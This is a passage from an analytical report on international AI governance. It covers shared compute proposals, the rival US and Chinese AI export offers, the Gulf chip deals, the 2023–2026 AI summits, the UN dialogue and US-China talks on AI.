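Most governments have no advanced chips to withhold and no leading AI company to regulate. They often want international cooperation to give them access to the chips, data centres and models that a few American and Chinese companies supply. Sharing some of these could give them a reason to accept common rules. Instead, the United States and China have mostly made separate offers, each through its own companies and on its own terms.

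### Proposals for shared infrastructure

Governments could pool compute by buying data centres together and dividing the machine time, as European states do through a joint body called EuroHPC. They could also build a shared research laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN publishes its results, and a discovery about particles gives no member much advantage over the others. Research on advanced AI might have military or commercial value, so members would find it harder not to worry that others would gain more than they did.

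Common security rules for data centres would involve less sharing, because each country would keep its own chips. Governments would agree on how operators should protect models from theft, check who rents their machines and report break-ins. Rich countries and companies could also pay into a fund for poorer countries.

The UN advisory body whose survey Chesterman cited has proposed two of these ideas. According to Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*, it recommended a network to give researchers worldwide computing resources and data, and a fund to invest in compute and models. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres suggested starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries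 with almost no AI capacity acquire basic skills, data and computing power.

One suggested source of funding was a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of these transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate. Because the contribution is voluntary, each company would be tempted to free-ride on the others.

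Progress on the fund has been slow. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, as UN Geneva (2026) reports. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund "soon", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), although more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the capacity-building network. The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, lists a milestone as complete, but this was only the delivery of the 2025 financing report.

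An African summit resolved in 2025 to create a much larger fund of $60 billion, but the United Nations report warned that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing.

These countries have a stake in how others regulate AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace the most advanced AI but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Such governments would find a limit on compute easier to support if it gave them a share of the compute still allowed.

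### The American offer

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to assemble a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a foreign buyer needs to use AI. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists five required layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. In the announcement, an under secretary hoped the world's next AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

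The programme's launch was late and sometimes confused, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). Companies still submitted 78 applications, three times what officials had expected, and a Commerce Department official called the contest with China a race America had to win (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 groups for the programme, which it had by then renamed, replacing "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. Packages that foreign buyers choose receive help from American diplomats, priority referrals for federal financing and faster export reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

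A day before naming the 33 groups, the department had published the rule requiring licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, which made faster reviews more valuable. Companies in the programme could get help with an obstacle that the same department had just created. The rule had other purposes, but together with the programme it gives Washington more influence over what these countries buy, and gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

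The companies had asked for this kind of support. In February 2025 Microsoft urged the new administration to loosen the AI Diffusion rule's caps on chip sales to countries such as India and the UAE, arguing that these countries would otherwise turn to China. In March OpenAI asked the White House to promote American AI abroad. The administration withdrew the rule in May and ordered the export programme in July. This is modest evidence of influence by the standard applied to the EU omnibus, because an administration that wanted more exports and less regulation might have done the same without being asked. According to a headline in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*, the Commerce Department also extended its consultation on the programme "in response to industry requests". This shows that companies had access, but not what they gained from it.

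Companies may also have wanted help with sales they would have made anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme to advance foreign policy rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. If eight of ten supported deals would have gone ahead without help, the government would be spending money and diplomatic effort on ten deals to influence two.

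### The Gulf agreements

The largest American offer came before the programme, in May 2025, when the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others joined the first one-gigawatt project. At about $50 billion per gigawatt, a common industry estimate, the whole campus would cost about $250 billion. The UN's $3 billion fund would cover just over 1 per cent of that.

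Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. G42 would have to build a data centre in the United States for each similar one it built in the UAE. The UAE also promised to align its national security rules with American ones, so that the chips would not reach China. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

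The United States took longer to approve deliveries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Even if all of them went to G42, they would amount to about a third of the yearly share Reuters had described. The approvals came with strict security and reporting requirements, according to *US Approves Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and UAE AI Companies* (2025).

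These requirements resemble the shared security rules that an international agreement might contain. They show that a government will accept outside conditions on its data centres if it gets enough in return. But American officials wrote them partly to keep China out, so China could hardly adopt them unchanged.

In December 2025 Washington also launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains from minerals to chips, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and others. The UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. The November 2026 rule imposed a licence requirement on Singapore, for example.

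### The Chinese offer

China has too few advanced chips to match the Gulf agreements, but its companies give away capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The rise is remarkable even though the two figures may not be measured in quite the same way. OpenRouter's customers compare models before choosing, so the Chinese share of all AI use is probably much lower.

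Free models can support paid services. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and also sells cloud computing, so a foreign company that adopts Qwen may end up renting Alibaba's servers. Huawei sells governments an "AI in a Box" package. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* says Chinese packages of this kind often come with financial incentives and with training that promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology. Senegal's national data centre, which opened in 2021, used Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan.

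Chinese diplomats present their country's offer of AI infrastructure as help with development. At a UN meeting in July 2026, China's representative said that countries should be able to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). China has also proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. The appeal to free choice suits China while the United States controls the best chips, and China might make it less often if Huawei ever held Nvidia's position.

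Chinese companies' lobbying requests are harder to trace because China has no public lobbying register like those in Brussels and Washington. One visible case is Huawei's 2019 proposal to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, to redesign the internet's basic protocol. Chinese state telecom companies supported it, while many Western governments and engineers opposed it because they thought it could lead to more state control. Huawei would have gained from a standard it had helped to write, and Beijing would have gained influence over the internet, so the proposal alone does not show whose idea it was.

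Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes the American and Chinese strategies as converging, since both promote exports and open models and treat safety as secondary. The main difference it identifies is that the United States intends to favour countries that join its "AI alliance" and copy its export controls.

### Why a purchase can limit later agreements

Farrell and Newman set out their idea of weaponised interdependence in a 2019 article. Global networks for money and information tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user prefers the network that most others already use. A state with legal power over a hub, and institutions able to use that power, can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example was SWIFT, the messaging service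 that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the company responded by disabling its newest models for everyone. By the end of the month the department had authorised their release to specific trusted partners, but foreign customers had seen that an American official could, without warning, switch off a service they relied on.

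How exposed a country is depends on what it has bought:

| Purchase | What the supplier's government could do later | Main cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Block replacements and technical support | New hardware and rewritten software |
| Cloud service | Cut off access | Moving data and applications |
| Closed model | Cut off access | Testing and adapting to another model |
| Open-weight model | Block newer versions | Testing and adapting to another model |

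The cost of switching suppliers grows with use. Suppose a health ministry runs ten applications on an American cloud service, and moving each one would cost $2 million. It will switch if a Chinese offer saves it more than $20 million. After three years it has forty applications, and the saving would have to exceed $80 million. The ministry's staff will also have trained on the American system, and its hospitals may have bought equipment that works only with it.

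Competing American and Chinese offers make common rules more expensive to adopt. Suppose ten countries have built data centres to an American security standard and ten others to a Chinese one, and that converting a country's data centres costs $50 million. Whichever standard the twenty countries choose, ten of them must spend a total of $500 million. If they had chosen before anyone started building, the cost would have been close to zero. Each new data centre raises the cost of switching and gives the companies that built it a reason to lobby for the standard they used.

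Some conditions restrict cooperation more directly. A country that has promised Washington to keep Chinese equipment out of its data centres can't easily join a pooled facility that uses Huawei chips. Malaysia ran into a similar problem in May 2025. The United States warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break its export rules. The following week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 Huawei processors, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later.

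Lock-in to models is less of a danger than it may seem, however. Chinese models gained most of the usage among OpenRouter's top models in about two years, so its customers can't have found switching very hard. A data centre in Abu Dhabi full of Nvidia chips can also run Chinese models such as Qwen. A rule that requires companies to report serious accidents works the same way on any chip. Lock-in is the greatest problem for rules that depend on hardware, such as location checks or security certificates for data centres, which are among the rules that inspectors would most like to have.

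### How far other countries can bargain

Countries between the two powers can bargain with them as well as buy from them. The UAE gave up Chinese equipment and got access to far more compute than most of America's allies have. It could bargain well because it was rich, had plenty of energy and could credibly have bought from China.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) compares three such countries, which it calls technological swing states. South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for security and chipmaking equipment. When Washington restricted equipment sales to China, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with each power on particular tasks, and companies elsewhere have adopted the AI governance guidelines it has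 published since 2019. India tries to reframe the discussion. As chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2023, it moved the emphasis from security towards development.

Tran argues that such countries could also act as intermediaries. If the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI, they may need audits and certificates from a third party both trust. Singapore could plausibly host the auditors for an agreement if neither power would let the other do the inspecting. That would directly address the lack of verification, but in Tran's examples countries gain influence or exemptions, and none certifies a deal between the rivals.

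Later events suggest that this influence is fragile. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would end South Korea's open-ended waivers, and then replaced them with yearly approvals. Tran also counts as a success South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion rule, but that rule was short-lived. Singapore's reputation for good governance did not keep it off the November 2026 licence list. Tran acknowledges that three cases can't establish a full causal theory. They are consistent with a simpler pattern, in which countries bargain more successfully before they commit themselves than afterwards. India seems to have noticed this, since a Just Security article describes it as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology.

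In Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, the political scientist J.P. Singh argues more broadly against looking only at the United States and China. His team applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups documents by their wording, to the AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. EU countries formed one group and Latin American countries another, with Spain appearing in both. The World Bank's approach resembled that of many developing countries. The United States and China did not group with any other country.

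Singh concludes that states are learning from one another and that something like global cooperation is already happening. Singh's method shows similarity better than influence, because two governments may use the same words after hiring the same consultants or reading the same UN report. Sharing ideas also doesn't give a country access to chips. But if most governments already describe AI policy in similar terms, they could agree on common rules among themselves and let the United States and China join later.

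### The Dubai telecommunications conference, 2012

In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how telephone companies carry and charge for international traffic. Governments disagreed about whether the treaty should cover the internet, which had since taken over much of that traffic.

The commercial dispute was over who should pay for networks. ETNO, an association of European telecom operators, wanted companies that send large amounts of data to pay the networks that deliver it. Google, which owns YouTube, would have been one of the largest payers. Its public campaign against the treaty gathered more than three million signatures and warned mostly about censorship, though it also mentioned tolls on services such as YouTube.

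The other dispute was over a proposal by Russia, China and several Arab states to give governments more authority over the internet, including its system of names and addresses. ICANN, an American non-profit, coordinated that system under a contract with the US government. The sponsors withdrew the proposal during the conference, but the final text still included articles on network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution gave the ITU a role in discussing the internet. American negotiators feared that governments would use these provisions to justify monitoring or censoring what people sent. During the conference, the House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 to oppose government control of the internet.

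An argument over access late in the conference resembles today's arguments about chips. Countries under American sanctions, including Cuba and Sudan, had complained about losing online services, and a majority voted to recognise states' right to access international telecommunications. The United States then refused to sign the treaty. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 (62 per cent) did so at the conference.

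Commercial motives can't fully explain the American refusal to sign, because the final treaty left out ETNO's payment scheme. Most EU governments also refused, even though European operators had proposed the scheme. Concern about state control seems to have mattered more than fees by the end. Google's lobbying may still have hardened the American position, since its campaign opposed state control as well as fees, and the American delegation included people from technology companies.

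The vote also did not simply follow alliances. South Korea and Singapore signed along with China and Russia, while India joined the United States and Japan in not signing. The countries that did not sign kept to the 1988 treaty, and the internet continued to work because private contracts between networks already governed most of its traffic. Advanced AI has no older treaty to fall back on, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

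## The AI summits and the United Nations dialogue, 2023–2026

There was no AI treaty to revise, so Britain began a new series of summits in 2023 and invited companies as well as countries. South Korea, France and India hosted the later ones. In 2025 the United Nations created its own forum and China proposed another. None of these summits or forums can force a state or a company to do anything, so governments give up little by taking part, and it is hard to tell what their participation has changed.

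### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration gave them no specific duties. They resolved to study the risks together and to write their own national policies, which they accepted might differ.

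China did not attend a smaller meeting on the second day. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten other countries and the EU met executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and others to discuss testing new models before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of this testing.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text the next day (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China signed neither. The ministers planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*), but that summit's statement contained none.

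France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people, compared with 100 at Bletchley. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from managing risks to promoting innovation and investment, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. The list of signatories to the summit's statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 58 countries, including China, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Four other countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the list.

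The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration, endorsed the one issued in New Delhi a year later. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) also lists China and Russia as endorsers. By 24 February 2026 there were 91 endorsers, made up of 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions safety or catastrophic harm.

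| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Warning of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Call for safety alongside innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | Praise for earlier summits' safety work |
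| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | None |

France and India wanted to attract AI investment, which is a simpler explanation for this change of agenda than company lobbying, though lobbying could also have caused it. A host that hopes to announce billions of euros of new data centres has little reason to spend the week discussing limits on the companies that will build them. If hosts compete for investment, companies can get a friendlier agenda without lobbying for it. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

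### The American and British refusals in Paris

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign the statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best guide to the administration's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

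Vance also made an argument similar to Stigler's. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a sensible question about a licensing law but a poor reason to reject the Paris statement, which regulated nobody and called for governments to avoid market concentration. Later in the speech, Vance told other countries that partnership with authoritarian regimes never pays off, an obvious reference to China. He thus used both suspicion of lobbying and rivalry with China as arguments against common rules. The speech suited companies that wanted light regulation, and would have done so even if none of them had lobbied.

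Britain's official complaint was almost the opposite. The minister Twycross (2025) told a member of the House of Lords that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address national security. Downing Street denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* says the refusal appears to result partly from strategic alignment with the United States.

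Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, although it offers no more on global governance or national security than the Paris statement did. This makes Britain's stated reasons for not signing in Paris less convincing and fits the view that it was following Washington, though British ministers may have expected less of the summits by 2026. The American signature is easier to explain, because the New Delhi text praises "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention the UN dialogue or scientific panel on AI that the Paris signatories had backed.

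### Whether companies kept the Seoul pledges

Companies made their most demanding promises at Seoul, where sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu among the first signatories. Zhipu had therefore accepted more specific commitments than its own government, which did not join the Seoul Declaration.

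Many companies missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Twelve of the twenty eventually published frameworks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists six signatories without one in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Mistral, Inflection AI, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the failures were not specific to China.

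Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The summit therefore prompted at most nine of the frameworks, and perhaps some improvements to the other three. CSIS found that none of the companies that had kept the promise presented its framework at the Paris summit. They showed new products instead.

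A published framework may also promise very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem was vague wording, which made it hard to predict what a company would do or to judge whether it had kept its word. A company that promises to withhold any model with "unacceptable" risks, and decides for itself what is unacceptable, can hardly break the promise. An outsider could check a promise to withhold any model that scored above 80 per cent on a named hacking test.

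*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outside reviewers to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. Such a review would test a company only against its own rules. Anthropic and G42 had committed to these reviews by May 2025.

### From pledges to laws

When the companies signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has led much of the international work on AI risks, told Tech Monitor that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Some places have since added regulation. California's SB 53 lets the state fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice also asks developers of the most capable models to write such frameworks. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model to copy and made it harder for companies to argue that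 they couldn't write one.

However, these laws mostly let companies choose their own thresholds, and because companies can be fined for breaking their frameworks, their lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. The strongest promise companies made in Seoul was to stop developing a model whose risks they could not control. Neither California nor New York has made this a general legal duty.

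Elsewhere, voluntary arrangements have replaced binding ones. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The pledges seem to have led to laws where legislators already wanted them, and to have given other governments something to cite instead of passing laws.

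The pledges at the next summit, in New Delhi, were less demanding. Companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* adds that they kept "flexibility" in how they would test. Both commitments are useful, and better testing could make models more reliable for hundreds of millions of people. But neither would require a company to delay a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage studies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, complained to Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

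### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as member states had agreed to do in the Global Digital Compact a year earlier. The resolution restricts their work to non-military AI, which leaves out the uses where rivals worry most about relative gains. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share best practices.

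Even so, the United States opposed the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with China and Russia. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated this position in New Delhi and urged countries to gain "strategic autonomy" by building on American technology.

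Neither UN body controls anything, and the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined even to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. But Washington may be worried about what the bodies could become, as it was about the telecommunications treaty in Dubai.

Other critics of the American position point to the risk of dependence. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in New Delhi that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch sells an alternative to American models, so he also had a commercial interest in making this argument. The argument looked more reasonable after Anthropic shut down its newest models that June.

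The British think tank Chatham House accepts part of the case against the UN, arguing that the organisation lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI and that decisions by consensus tend towards the lowest common denominator. It blames both the United States and China for the wider deadlock. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it sees no reason to bind them by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. This may explain why nobody has put forward a serious treaty, but it cannot explain the refusals in Paris, because the statement there did not provide for inspections.

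All 193 member states could attend the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Many governments evidently see the lack of AI as a more urgent problem than its dangers. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for concrete implementation at the close. They had no power to implement anything, and the Dialogue's mandate covers just one more session, in New York in May 2027.

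### Shared scientific assessment

The most useful product of these meetings has been an agreed account of the evidence. The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit. The first full version, which had more than a hundred contributors, appeared a week before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) continued the series. The UN panel then completed a preliminary report in three months. The panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

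The two reports identify many of the same risks, though this is a little less reassuring because Bengio led both. There are better signs of influence in national law. Experts at a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the international reports' main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law. They also said that California's incident-reporting rules draw on the international safety report. Two governments that use the same definition of a serious incident could compare their records without signing an agreement to do so.

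Shared evidence could also make an agreement more attractive. In the earlier example, an agreement was worth 4 to one state and 6 to its rival, while a race was worth 2 to each. The state with the smaller share preferred the agreement if k, its sensitivity to the gap, was below 1. If both states concluded from a scientific report that a race was worth only 1 to each, that state would prefer the agreement for any k below 1.5. A state with k between 1 and 1.5 would then accept the deal without becoming any less suspicious of its rival. Officials in both capitals would have to believe the report, though, and the experts disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously without stronger evidence.

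### China's organisation and the choice of forums

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi promoted it that autumn at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders whose main session the United States skipped. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the organization. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai.

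The Chinese government presents the organisation as a public good that would help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap", and contrasts it with exclusive clubs. Several experts at the July discussion thought it was more for appearances. It had no Western signatories and few African ones, and it offered no clear commitments. Both descriptions could be partly true, since training officials in poorer countries would help those countries and also make the officials more familiar with Chinese technology and standards. The organisation's voting rules and budget should show how far Beijing controls it and whether members that buy American chips get the same help as others. For now, China gives most of its practical help through open models, which require no membership.

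The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, its partnership on technology supply chains. Ten more members joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and Panama, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Some experts doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer, because it had published no framework or roadmap. Many members wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American models.

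A government can belong to several of these groups or choose the one that requires the least of it. India joined Pax Silica while hosting a summit whose declaration both powers endorsed. This freedom helps smaller states bargain, but it can weaken the rules on offer. Suppose one forum gives a country technical help worth $15 million a year and requires it to run an incident-reporting system that costs $10 million. A rival forum offers help worth $12 million and requires nothing. The country gains $5 million from the first and $12 million from the second, so if it can join only one, it will choose the second. To compete, the first forum will have to drop its requirement or find another $7 million a year.

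The number of forums also suits large companies, which can afford to attend all of them. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. In July Nvidia's Jensen Huang and senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the members of a new UN-backed commission that also includes heads of state. The executives had access, but nobody has shown that it changed a text. The G7 leaders did not mention the group's voluntary reporting framework for AI developers in their declarations, although their governments had updated it only a month before, but they may have left it out because they cared more about child safety and supply chains.

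Having many forums does allow some division of labour, since scientists could assess risks in one while engineers agreed on tests in another. One of the experts compared the UN's most plausible role to that of a conductor, coordinating existing institutions. But none of these groups can substitute for the United States and China. The experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two governments first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

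## Direct talks between the United States and China

Direct talks on AI between the United States and China require only two governments to agree, and they can cover military AI, which the UN dialogue leaves out. Since 2024 the talks have produced a shared position on nuclear weapons and a plan for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but no limit on the AI either country may build.

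### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials from both governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement.

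In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this the most significant result of talks with otherwise modest outcomes. A Chinese account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), describes the commitment in almost the same words as the White House. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments did not schedule a second round.

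During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. China's much shorter announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), confirmed the dialogue but did not mention a protocol, guardrails or criminals.

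On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and both governments then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while China called it an "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November".

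*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's statement still used "AI". The new name may only reflect Trump's taste. The difference could cause trouble if Chinese officials took "SI incidents" to mean failures of the most powerful models, while American officials expected to hear about failures of ordinary ones too.

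The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are harder to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, without specifying them. A day later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further, saying both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action.

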